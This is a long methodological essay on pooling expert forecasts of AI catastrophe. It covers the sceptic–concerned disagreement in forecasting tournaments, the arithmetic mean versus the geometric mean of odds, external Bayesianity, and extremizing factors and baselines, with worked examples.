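**Weak incentives.** In the XPT's journal report, Karger and colleagues argue that people look for evidence that confirms their views once they no longer risk embarrassment from being wrong. Money seems to matter less than this risk, because the Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers the same regardless of accuracy but showed them their scores. Karger and colleagues cite as support the finding that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term.

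That pattern would also appear if those people expected the danger to come later. But they also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be, which is harder to explain away and suggests that they had a distorted picture of the debate. This can't explain why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts, though, and in the later project the sceptics worked far more hours than the job required.

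Some of the cruxes directly concern distrust of the other side's judgment. The table shows each group's median forecast of catastrophe if an event happens by 2030 and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if yes | Concerned: if no | Sceptics: if yes | Sceptics: if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
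| Superforecasters as a group change their view of AI risk | 28% | 17% | 1.0% | 0.02% |

If leading alignment researchers became much less worried, the median concerned participant would too, but the median sceptic wouldn't react at all. This was the crux expected to push the two sides furthest apart. Sceptics would respond strongly to other superforecasters, and the concerned group would also take some notice of them.

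Rosenberg and colleagues think the forecasters here are more likely to be deferring to people whose reasoning they trust than merely conforming, because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that something surprising has come to light. Such deference can be sensible, but it means that the two groups would interpret the same announcement differently.

Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group). But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

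The XPT's follow-up survey also suggests that a good part of the disagreement is about how fast things happen after powerful AI arrives. Hadshar reports that among participants who answered it, AI experts had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 2% and superforecasters at 0.225%, a ninefold difference. Assuming human-level AI arrives by 2070, the survey's figures were 6% and 1% for extinction by 2100, and 7% and 3% for extinction by 2200. Only about 20 AI experts answered, and the survey did not define extinction.

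The two groups' different starting points probably underlie many of their other disagreements. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what has happened to less intelligent species after a more intelligent one arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of forecasting anything.

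*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that two perfectly rational people must have equal estimates if they start from the same probabilities and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. When people continue to disagree openly, at least one of these assumptions is false, and the most doubtful is that they started from the same probabilities.

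Suppose the panellists at 0.1% and 30% in the invented panel both started from 3%, and each has separate evidence that the other hasn't seen. The first panellist's evidence divided the odds by about 31, and the second's multiplied them by about 14. If they explain their evidence to each other, both should end up at 1.4%.

If two panellists have seen the same evidence, agree on its strength, and differ only in their starting probabilities, they have nothing to exchange in a debate. New evidence won't bring their log odds closer either. Evidence that multiplies the odds by ten would move one panellist from 0.1% to 1% and the other from 30% to 81%, but the distance between their log odds would stay the same.

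Real people don't update this neatly, so their failure to converge doesn't prove that different starting points caused the disagreement. But if missing information had been the main problem, eight weeks of explaining should have closed much more of the gap.

### What the aggregator is left with

Some readers treat the sceptics' steady views as evidence against the concerned group's position. In the comments on the project summary, one superforecaster argues that if careful people spend many hours on a complicated argument and still don't accept it, the argument probably isn't good enough. Another participant replies that the organisers had picked those people because they were sceptical. The superforecaster answers that the XPT's superforecasters hadn't been picked that way, and they didn't change their minds either.

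The argument has some merit, but it applies to both sides. The concerned participants also spent weeks hearing the best objections to their view, and several of them had strong forecasting records on short-range questions. An aggregator cannot resolve the disagreement by giving more weight to the better forecasters, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation in the XPT between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

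An organiser can at least find out what kind of disagreement remains after a debate. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral. Better wording can resolve a definitional dispute, and research can settle some factual ones. After a good debate, a panel on AI catastrophe will mostly have causal disputes left, about what very capable AI would do and how people would respond.

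Averaging the forecasts doesn't resolve the disagreements between the two groups. The final medians were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Their simple average is 10%, five times the highest sceptic's final forecast, and their geometric mean of odds is 1.7%, lower than any forecast in the concerned group. Neither average comes with an explanation of how the world works that the participants could defend. Splitting the participants into two camps also oversimplifies their views. The highest sceptic's forecast was 20,000 times the lowest, a larger ratio than that between the two medians, so "sceptic" covers several quite different views.

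Keeping the camps separate lets the aggregator learn from events that neither camp expects to change its mind. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of a positive METR finding, and the median sceptic gave 1%. If an aggregator gives the two views equal weight and uses each group's median forecasts for both outcomes, the combined risk of catastrophe is about 12%. A positive finding would be 25 times as likely on the concerned view, so that view's weight would rise to 96% and the combined risk to 24%. Without a finding by the end of 2030, the concerned view's weight would fall to 43% and the combined risk to about 10%. Most of the rise after a positive finding would come from the shift in weight, since the concerned group's own forecast would barely change.

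The equal starting weights are a judgment for which the debate gave no basis. The calculation also assumes that the camp with the better forecast about AI capabilities in 2030 is more likely to be right about catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues leave that question open, and a camp could be right about how capable AI becomes but wrong about what it then does.

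## Choosing a pooling formula

The two final medians from the adversarial collaboration pool to 10% or 1.7%, depending on the formula. There are no past catastrophes to test the formulas on, so an aggregator has to choose one based on what the forecasts represent.

### Three formulas

The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of forecasters, n:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

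The median is the middle answer, or the average of the middle two if n is even. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the forecasters' odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. Averaging the log odds does the same thing:

pooled log odds = (ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))) / n.

The invented panel's log odds add up to −19.14, so their average is −3.83. That means odds of 0.0218, or a probability of 2.1%.

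Using odds matters because a geometric mean of raw probabilities is inconsistent. For forecasts of 1% and 20%, it gives a 4.5% chance that the event happens and an 89% chance that it doesn't, which add up to only 93.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 4.8% and 95.2%.

The table shows what each formula gives for the panel, and what happens if one forecaster becomes much more extreme.

| Formula | Original panel | Lowest answer 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | Highest answer 90% instead of 30% |
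|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.5% | 8.5% | 20.5% |
| Median | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.1% | 0.5% | 3.8% |

Dividing the lowest answer by 1,000 lowers the arithmetic mean by only 0.02 percentage points, but it divides the pooled odds in the last row by about 4, the fifth root of 1,000. Raising the highest answer more than doubles the arithmetic mean but doesn't quite double the geometric mean of odds. The median doesn't change in either case, which protects it against typing errors and trolls but also discards whatever the extreme forecasters know.

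### Updating on new evidence

Suppose two forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 20%. They then see evidence that both consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first moves to 9.2% and the second to 71%. An aggregator could pool these new forecasts, or could pool the old ones and update the result on the same evidence.

| Formula | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
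|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 54% | 40% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 33% | 33% |

Genest, McConway and Schervish, in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, call a formula externally Bayesian if the order makes no difference, a term they credit to Madansky (1964). Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain technical conditions only the geometric formula has this property. (On a yes-or-no question, the median of an odd number of forecasters has it too, since a shared update leaves them in the same order. Genest's theorem concerns whole probability distributions, and separate medians need not add up to one.)

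The property is appealing because it makes the panel behave like one consistent Bayesian, but it assumes that the evidence has no bearing on which forecaster to trust, and often it does. Suppose the evidence had a 50% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance otherwise. The forecaster who put the catastrophe at 20% gave the evidence a 14% chance of appearing, and the one who put it at 1% gave it only 5.5%. If the two started with equal weight, the one who predicted the evidence better should now have a weight of 72%. With those weights, the arithmetic mean of the updated forecasts is 54%, the same as averaging the original forecasts and then updating. So averaging probabilities is also consistent, provided that the aggregator updates the weights along with the forecasts, as in the earlier calculation about the two camps and the METR finding.

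### Adding up the causes

Averaging log odds has its own inconsistency. Suppose a catastrophe could come from misuse of AI or from loss of control, but not both. One forecaster gives misuse 1% and loss of control 20%, and the other gives the reverse. Both put the total at 21%, so averaging the log odds of their totals gives 21%. But averaging the log odds for each cause separately gives about 4.8% per cause, or 9.6% in total.

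Suppose an event can happen through either of two mutually exclusive causes. One expert gives the first cause a 20% chance and the second 1%, and another expert gives the reverse, so both put the total at 21%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 10.5% for each cause, which adds up to 21%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 4.8% for each cause, which adds up to 9.6%, but it gives 21% when applied directly to their totals.

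The forum essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives this failure as its first argument. In its example, one of three events must happen, and three experts disagree about which one. Averaging the log odds gives each event 32.5%, so the probabilities sum to less than 100%. A commenter suggested scaling them up to sum to 100%. The author replied that the pooled probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

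Pooling all the outcomes in one step makes the figures add up, but the result still depends on how the outcomes are divided. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the method with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert gives the beds 60%, 36% and 4%, and the other gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. In odds, those are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. The geometric mean is 15:3:2, which converts to 75%, 15% and 10%. But if the aggregator had asked only whether the monster was under the first bed, the pooled answer would have been 68%. For the two forecasters above, pooling their answers for misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe gives a total risk of 10%, half the figure they both agreed on.

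An aggregator who wants to publish a breakdown by cause should therefore average probabilities. They could also pool the total first, then split it among the causes according to the average share forecasters assign to each.

### Different evidence or different models

Each formula has a property that the other lacks, so comparing these properties doesn't settle the choice. It is more useful to ask why the forecasters disagree.

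Forecasters may share a model of how the world works but have seen different evidence. Log odds are then the natural scale, because each piece of independent evidence adds a fixed amount to them. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) explains that the ideal procedure adds up what each forecaster's evidence contributes and counts the shared starting probability only once. Averaging the log odds isn't quite the same, but *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists situations in which the average is exactly right, including one in which two forecasters report the same evidence.

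The forecasts alone don't show whether the forecasters saw the same evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket with a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two people each see a flip that lands heads. Both should think there is a 2/3 chance that the coin has two heads. If they saw the same flip, the pooled answer should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, it should be 4/5. All three formulas give 2/3 in either case, because an average can't be higher than the highest forecast. Extremizing is meant to correct for this.

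Forecasters may instead hold rival models, one of which is roughly right, but the aggregator doesn't know which. The overall probability is then the average of the models' risk estimates, each weighted by the chance that its model is right. If the models are equally likely to be right, this is the arithmetic mean. For the invented panel the mean is 8.5%, and the two highest forecasts contribute 8 of those 8.5 percentage points. Their large influence follows from the assumption that any of the models could be right. If there is a one-in-five chance that the panellist at 30% has the right model, the overall risk is at least 6%, however low the other four forecasts are.

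Defenders of averaging log odds reply that an extreme forecast often reflects more knowledge. One of them tested this with a simulation in the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*. The event's probability started at 50%, and each simulated expert checked the same stream of news about it once, at a random time. Those who checked later knew more and tended to give more extreme forecasts. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings.

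The starting point of 50% matters, though. The essay gives an example in which the less extreme forecaster seems to have the information. Two experts forecast the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every sequence the same probability, about 1 in a million, while the other gives one particular sequence a probability of 10%. Anyone who knew nothing special about the coin would say 1 in a million, but a forecast of 10% needs a reason. The sensible starting point for an AI catastrophe might be 50%, or it might be much lower, as with the coin. If it is 0.1%, the panellist at 30% has moved furthest from it and the one at 0.1% hasn't moved at all, yet averaging log odds still treats the 0.1% as strong evidence of safety.

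### Comparisons on resolved questions

Averaging log odds has usually performed best when researchers tested the formulas on real questions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) compared formulas using forecasts from over 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. A log-odds formula with an extra parameter that extremizes the result outperformed several widely used alternatives. Even without that parameter, averaging log odds did better than taking the arithmetic mean or the median.

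Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar compared formulas on 123 questions that 44 superforecasters had answered. The average Brier score was 0.132 for the arithmetic mean and 0.128 for averaged log odds. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, ran a larger comparison on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Here are his results with equal weights, where a log score closer to zero is better:

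| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | −0.410 |
| Median | 0.134 | −0.418 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | −0.439 |
| The same forecast of 36% every time | 0.230 | −0.652 |

The pooling formulas rank in the same order under both scores, but the differences between them are small. Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds improved the Brier score by 0.008. Keeping the arithmetic mean and giving more weight to recent forecasts improved it by twice as much.

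Random error probably explains part of the advantage. Suppose two people's evidence points to 1%, but one overstates the odds tenfold and the other understates them tenfold, so they answer 9.2% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 4.6%, while averaging the log odds gives 1%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* describes how random error pulls the arithmetic mean towards 50%, and notes that it doesn't have this effect on the median or, arguably, on averaged log odds.

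Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, measured the effects of averaging in four years of data from the Good Judgment Project. For untrained people forecasting 30 days ahead, averaging probabilities reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by 0.07, but it also added bias and lost information, which cancelled 0.02 of that gain. Averaging on a stretched scale similar to log odds removed almost all of the added bias.

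This evidence probably doesn't carry over very far to a one-off catastrophe. The answer was yes on 36% of the Metaculus questions and on 23 of the superforecasters' 123, so most sensible forecasts were well away from zero, and the formulas hardly differ in that range. For forecasts of 20%, 30% and 40%, the arithmetic mean is 30% and the geometric mean of odds is 29.3%. On the invented panel, the arithmetic mean is four times the geometric mean of odds.

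The data also contain little information about very small probabilities. The Metaculus comparison used forecasts between 1% and 99%, which would exclude the panel's two lowest answers. In the tournament studies, researchers had to replace forecasts of exactly zero to keep the log odds finite. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar changed them to 0.1%, and in the 2022 study Satopää and colleagues changed them to 1%. If the panel's lowest forecaster had answered zero, changing that answer to 0.1% would give a pooled estimate of 2.1%, and changing it to 1% would give 3.3%. Changing zeros to 1% would also rank a forecast of zero above a forecast of 0.1%.

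For repeated forecasts by AI models, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) finds that averaging log odds doesn't consistently beat averaging probabilities. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) learns the coefficients for each scale from historical forecasts instead of using a fixed formula, but nobody can do that for catastrophes.

### How the choice of score matters

The formulas also differ in how badly they can perform. An aggregator who doesn't know whom to trust could pick one panellist's forecast at random. The table compares each formula's score for the invented panel with the average score from picking at random.

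| Score and formula | If the catastrophe happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, arithmetic mean | 0.013 better | 0.013 better |
| Brier, geometric mean of odds | 0.108 worse | 0.020 better |
| Log, arithmetic mean | 1.46 better | 0.009 better |
| Log, geometric mean of odds | 0.076 better | 0.076 better |

The arithmetic mean beats the random pick in every case. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* proves that, for any panel, the mean forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, under the Brier score or a log-based one. It notes that the proof doesn't extend to averaged log odds, and the second row shows how those can fail.

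Each formula suits a different score. The arithmetic mean gains the same amount under the Brier score whether or not the event happens, and the geometric mean of odds does so under the log score. Sevilla's data don't support choosing the formula to match the score, because the geometric mean of odds won under both. For a catastrophe, the asymmetry in the third row seems more important, since the arithmetic mean gains little if the catastrophe doesn't happen and a great deal if it does. That appeals to anyone who most fears being unprepared, but it doesn't make 8.5% the more accurate estimate.

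### Estimates that span orders of magnitude

People who work on extinction risk have argued about this choice online. One analyst fitted several probability distributions to the same data, got extinction risks that spanned many orders of magnitude, and pooled them with the median. A prominent defender of averaging log odds replied that he would use the arithmetic mean in this case. He took a high mean as a sign that most of the uncertainty came from the possibility of a fat-tailed distribution, in which enormous disasters are not vanishingly rare. The priority would then be to find out whether the data could rule out that distribution. He suggested reporting both figures, but the analyst still preferred the median.

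A critic of averaging log odds imagined two surveyors estimating the chance that a holiday rental will collapse tonight. One says 50% and the other says 1 in 10 trillion. The geometric mean of their odds is about 1 in 3 million, which suggests the rental is safe, but the critic still wouldn't stay there. Others objected that two competent surveyors would almost never disagree this much. Either one of them knows something decisive or someone has made a serious mistake, and we can't determine which from a pooling formula.

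Two examples in the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* use the same numbers, but a different pooling formula does better in each. In the first, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth, who is wrong, says 1 in 10. The second asks whether someone will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people work out from the length of the sequence that the chance is about 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. In both cases, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100 and the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. The geometric mean is much closer to the truth for the lottery, where the arithmetic mean makes the ticket look like a bargain, but it is far too low for the virus.

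The dispute about AI looks more like a clash of models than a difference in evidence, given how little eight weeks of explanation changed. But people within one camp may disagree mainly because of noise and scattered information. It therefore makes sense to average log odds within each camp and probabilities between them. Suppose the invented panellists at 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% share one model and those at 10% and 30% share another. Averaging log odds within the groups gives 0.47% and 18%. The overall estimate then depends on the chance that the second model is right:

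| Chance that the more worried model is right | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.2% |

On this view, using the panel's geometric mean of odds (2.1%) amounts to giving the model that implies the higher risk slightly less than a 10% chance of being right, and using the arithmetic mean (8.5%) amounts to giving it a 46% chance. An aggregator may find it easier to defend one of those chances than a formula.

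Careful panellists have already allowed for the chance that the other side is right. Someone who gives the higher-risk model even a 1% chance, and accepts that it implies an 18% risk, can't coherently forecast less than 0.18%. Treating that person's overall forecast as the output of a single model would count some of the doubt twice. The organiser can avoid this by asking every panellist for a forecast under each model and the probability that each model is right.

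## Deciding whether to extremize

An average of several forecasts, whether of probabilities or of log odds, always lies between the lowest forecast and the highest. The right answer can lie outside that range if the forecasters hold different evidence that points the same way. The usual correction is extremizing, which means moving the pooled forecast further from a starting point, traditionally 50%. Moving the forecast closer to it is called anti-extremizing.

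On the log-odds scale, one formula covers both:

pooled log odds = b + d(m − b).

Here m is the average of the forecasters' log odds, b is the log odds of the starting point (the baseline), and d is the factor. A factor of 1 leaves the average unchanged. Factors above 1 extremize, factors between 0 and 1 anti-extremize, and a factor of 0 returns the baseline whatever the forecasts. With a baseline of 50%, b is zero and the formula multiplies the average log odds by d.

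### Why averages tend to be too cautious

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues justify extremizing by random error and by forecasters' awareness that they might be missing evidence.

Random error pulls the arithmetic mean towards 50% because the probability scale is compressed at its ends. It has little or no such effect on the median or the average log odds.

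This is more an argument against the arithmetic mean than for extremizing. The arithmetic mean of the invented panel's forecasts is 8.5%, and bringing it down to 2.1% requires extremizing away from 50% by a factor of 1.6. Averaging the log odds gives 2.1% without extremizing. An aggregator who averages log odds and then extremizes to remove noise is probably correcting for the same thing twice.

Missing evidence affects every kind of average. A sensible forecaster who has only part of the evidence stays fairly close to the starting probability. Averaging such forecasts gives a result that is also fairly close to it, even though the panel together knows much more than any one member. If five people start from 50%, find separate evidence, and all say 60%, each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5. Together, their evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times, which gives 88%.

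Baron and colleagues show that one type of adjustment can remove most of both distortions, with different settings for the mean and the median. Noise distorts the mean but not the median, so comparing the two settings helps separate the effects, but this requires resolved questions.

### How much depends on shared evidence

The factor for separate evidence follows from Bayes' rule. Two forecasters start from the same odds, O. One has evidence that multiplies the odds by A, and the other has independent evidence that multiplies them by B. They report OA and OB, but someone who had both pieces of evidence would say OAB. Multiplying the two reports gives O²AB, which counts the starting odds twice, so the aggregator has to divide by O once:

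combined odds = (OA × OB) / O.

In log odds, this means adding the two forecasts and subtracting b. The two forecasts sum to 2m, so the result is 2m − b, or b + 2(m − b). The right factor is therefore 2. For n forecasters with separate evidence, the same argument gives a factor of n.

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* gives an example in which two forecasters both start from 80%, or odds of 4. Each finds evidence that doubles the odds, so each reports odds of 8, or 89%. The right combined forecast doubles the starting odds twice, to 16, or 94%. Multiplying the two reported odds counts the starting odds twice, so the result is 64, or 98.5%, unless the extra 4 is divided out.

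If the two forecasters had seen the same evidence, the right answer would be their shared forecast of 89%, so the extremizing factor would be 1.

Most panels fall somewhere between these cases. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* derives a factor for interchangeable forecasters whose evidence follows a bell curve. Apart from some adjustments to the scale, it is

d = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

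where r is the correlation between any two forecasters' evidence. This is also the formula for how many independent forecasters a panel amounts to.

| Correlation between forecasters' evidence | Factor for 2 forecasters | Factor for 5 | Factor for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a large panel, a little overlap in the forecasters' information removes most of the extremizing correction. Discussion increases the overlap, so the extremizing factor should be smaller after a Delphi exercise or a debate. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* cites Tetlock and Gardner's finding that extremizing doesn't help teams of superforecasters much, because they are good at sharing information.

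### A factor for the worst case

An aggregator rarely knows how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a factor that works tolerably well whatever the overlap. They imagine an opponent who sees the aggregator's method and then arranges the experts' evidence to make it perform as badly as possible. For k experts, their factor is

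d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1).

This gives a factor of 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, approaching √3 (about 1.73) as the panel grows. The factor stays this low because the experts might all have the same evidence, in which case any factor above 2 does worse under squared error than ignoring them and forecasting the baseline.

Neyman and Roughgarden measure performance by comparing each method with an ideal forecaster who has all the experts' evidence and knows how it fits together. The table shows how much of the ideal forecaster's improvement over the baseline each method is guaranteed to achieve with five experts.

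| Method | Guaranteed share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Trust one expert at random | 20% |
| Average the forecasts | 34% |
| Any method that doesn't use the baseline | At most 36% |
| Average, then extremize from the known baseline | 41% |

Averaging is close to the best an aggregator can do without knowing the baseline the experts started from, and most of the value of extremizing comes from knowing that baseline.

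The guarantee requires all the experts to reason correctly from the same starting estimate, which the aggregator must also know. It applies when they are estimating a quantity, such as next year's economic growth, and error is measured as the squared distance from the truth. Their evidence must also have diminishing returns, in a sense that Neyman and Roughgarden call projective substitutes. Roughly, revealing one more expert's evidence must make it easier for one group of experts to predict what another group believes.

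That last condition rules out evidence that is useful only in combination. If two people each see a separate coin flip and the event happens only when the flips differ, both will forecast 50%, although together they know the answer, and no pooling formula can recover it from their forecasts. Catastrophes could involve evidence of this kind. A virologist might know that only one difficult step stands between a terrorist and a dangerous pathogen, while an AI researcher knows that a new model can do that step. Neither would be very alarmed alone. They need to talk to each other, because extremizing their forecasts would not combine what they know.

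Sevilla applied the factor to the log odds of yes-or-no questions and tentatively recommended it as a default. He acknowledges that this goes beyond what the theorem proves. Neyman told him that it wasn't clear what the baseline means in this setting, and that the factor should ultimately come from data. Neyman also suspects that aggregators should extremize less when forecasts are close together, because agreement suggests that the forecasters know the same things.

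### What extremizing gained on real questions

Early results from geopolitical tournaments supported extremizing. Mellers and colleagues found that it improved averaged forecasts of international events (cited in Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar). Satopää, Baron and colleagues found that the extremized log-odds formula outperformed the other methods they tested on 69 geopolitical questions, and that the best extremizing factor was somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92.

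With a baseline of 50%, that range of factors would put the invented panel's forecast anywhere between 1.2% and 1 in 3.3 million. For a pooled forecast of 30%, the factors at the two ends of the range give 27% and 3.5%. A poorly chosen factor distorts tournament forecasts much less than catastrophe forecasts, because tournament forecasts usually start closer to 50%.

Sevilla tested the worst-case factor on his 899 resolved Metaculus questions. With equal weights for all forecasters, he found:

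| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Average log odds, no extremizing | 0.130 | −0.410 |
| Extremize from 50% | 0.126 | −0.393 |
| Extremize from 36% | 0.120 | −0.377 |

The last row uses the questions' actual base rate, 36%. Extremizing from 50% improved the Brier score by 0.004, and replacing 50% with the base rate improved it by another 0.006, so choosing the right baseline helped more than the decision to extremize. Sevilla concedes he knew the base rate only in hindsight, but it seems to have been fairly stable. When he resampled the questions, the share of yes answers was usually between 33% and 38%.

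The gain from extremizing also seems to have faded. Another analyst of the Metaculus data pointed out that its forecasters had been underconfident by 22% before 2020, on the site's own measure, but by only 4% afterwards. A factor fitted to underconfident forecasts from the past will help in future only if the underconfidence continues. The analyst chose the factor that would have worked best on the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones. Over roughly the last 200 questions, the results were almost the same as without extremizing. A fixed factor of 2.5, which Sevilla had once suggested as a rule of thumb, made the log score worse.

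Metaculus's algorithm extremizes forecasts, but its results don't show whether extremizing helps. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports a Brier score of 0.122 for the algorithm and 0.127 for the plain community forecast. But the algorithm also gives more weight to people with good records, as *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* explains, so extremizing may account for little of that small gain.

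Both findings make sense if forecasters' evidence overlaps more than it used to. People on Metaculus can see the community forecast and read one another's comments. Experts forecasting an AI catastrophe have usually read the same well-known arguments before joining a panel.

### The missing baseline

For five forecasters the worst-case factor is about 1.5. The invented panel's average log odds are −3.83, or 2.1%. With a baseline of 50%, b is zero and the formula gives

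1.5 × (−3.83) = −5.74,

which is 0.32%. With a baseline of 0.1%, b is −6.91 and the formula gives

−6.91 + 1.5 × (−3.83 + 6.91) = −2.29,

which is 9.2%. The forecasts and the factor are the same in both calculations, but one cuts the panel's estimate to less than a sixth and the other more than quadruples it.

| Baseline | Anti-extremized (d = 0.75) | Unchanged (d = 1) | Extremized (d = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
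| 50% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 0.32% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 0.95% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 9.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.56% | 2.1% | 24% |

In the last column, a lower starting probability leads to a higher answer because the forecasts are fixed. If the panellists started from 0.01%, they must have found strong evidence of danger to reach their forecasts, and if they started from 50%, they must have found strong evidence of safety. Extremizing assumes that each panellist found some of this evidence separately, so it moves the answer further in the direction the evidence points. With a factor of 1.5, every tenfold cut in the baseline's odds multiplies the pooled odds by about 3.2.

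The same reversal can happen on questions that have a historical base rate, as it did with the two 30% rain forecasts when the base rate changed. But for those questions, you can usually look up roughly what probability the forecasters started from.

The common version of extremizing pushes a forecast towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, so many aggregators use 50% as the baseline without discussing it. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes this practice but adds that moving directly away from a prior probability is more precise. A baseline of 50% implies that a person who knew nothing specific would think an AI catastrophe as likely as not. It also can't hold for every related question. If misuse, loss of control and AI-assisted war were mutually exclusive causes, baselines of 50% for each would add up to 150%.

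Extremizing from 50% also puts the panel's score at risk. Under the log score, a forecast of 0.32% has a better expected score than 2.1% only if the true risk is below about 1%. An aggregator who extremizes this way is therefore assuming that the risk is lower than three of the five panellists think, though this assumption isn't explicit in the formula.

Borrowed reference classes don't narrow the choice enough. Freitas-Groff's starting probabilities for extinction by 2070 ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The panel forecast a different event, but if the range for an AI catastrophe were equally wide, the extremized estimate could be anything from 0.7% to 24%. The panel's original answers ran from 0.1% to 30%, so most of the disagreement that pooling was meant to resolve would return.

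Alex Mennen, commenting on Sevilla's post, suggests two ways to find a better baseline. One is to use an earlier forecast of the same question. If last year's panel pooled to 1.5% and this year's pools to 2.1%, extremizing by a factor of 1.5 gives 2.5%. This is much safer because it extremizes only the year's change. But it is right only if the panellists learned different things during the year, and most important news about AI reaches all of them.

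Mennen's other idea is to ask calibrated generalists who have done little research, and treat their pooled answer as the experts' starting point. That could work well on short-range questions. On AI catastrophe, nobody knows whether the generalists are calibrated, and the experts may never have started from the generalists' estimate. If superforecasters' low estimates were used as the starting point, extremizing would also push the result above the experts' own average, so the superforecasters' scepticism would raise the estimated risk.

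An organiser could instead ask each panellist what probability they would have given before considering any evidence specific to AI. If the panellists' evidence is separate, the average log odds of these starting probabilities can serve as b. The answers are unlikely to be precise, since few people can set aside what they have learned from years of reading, but very different answers would at least show that no single baseline describes the panel.

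### When the average is already too extreme

The definition of extremizing depends on the baseline too. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, raising a rain forecast from 30% to 40% moves it closer to 50% but further from the base rate. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* therefore counts this as extremizing, although older definitions would count it as the opposite.

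Shared evidence can make anti-extremizing the right choice. In one of that paper's examples, two experts estimate the probability that a borrower will default. Both start from 50% because the default rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each then sees the outcomes of two past loans. The first sees two defaults and says 75%, while the second sees one default and one repayment and says 50%.

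If the experts saw four different loans, three of them defaulted, and the right forecast is 67%, which is further from 50% than their average of 62.5%. If they had one loan in common, it must have been a default, because the first expert saw only defaults. Together they then saw three loans, two of which defaulted, so the right forecast is 60%. The average is too high because it counts the shared default twice.

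The published version of this work, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, reports that its method anti-extremized in between 18% and 73% of cases on several public data sets. The method anti-extremized much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. One likely reason is that a forecaster on the opposite side from the others may have private evidence strong enough to outweigh what everyone knows, and a simple average underweights that evidence.

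The invented panel's forecasts fall on both sides of every baseline between 0.1% and 30%. If the right baseline is anywhere in that range, this warning sign applies, and extremizing as usual could be a mistake. How far to move the combined forecast, and in which direction, still depends on the baseline.

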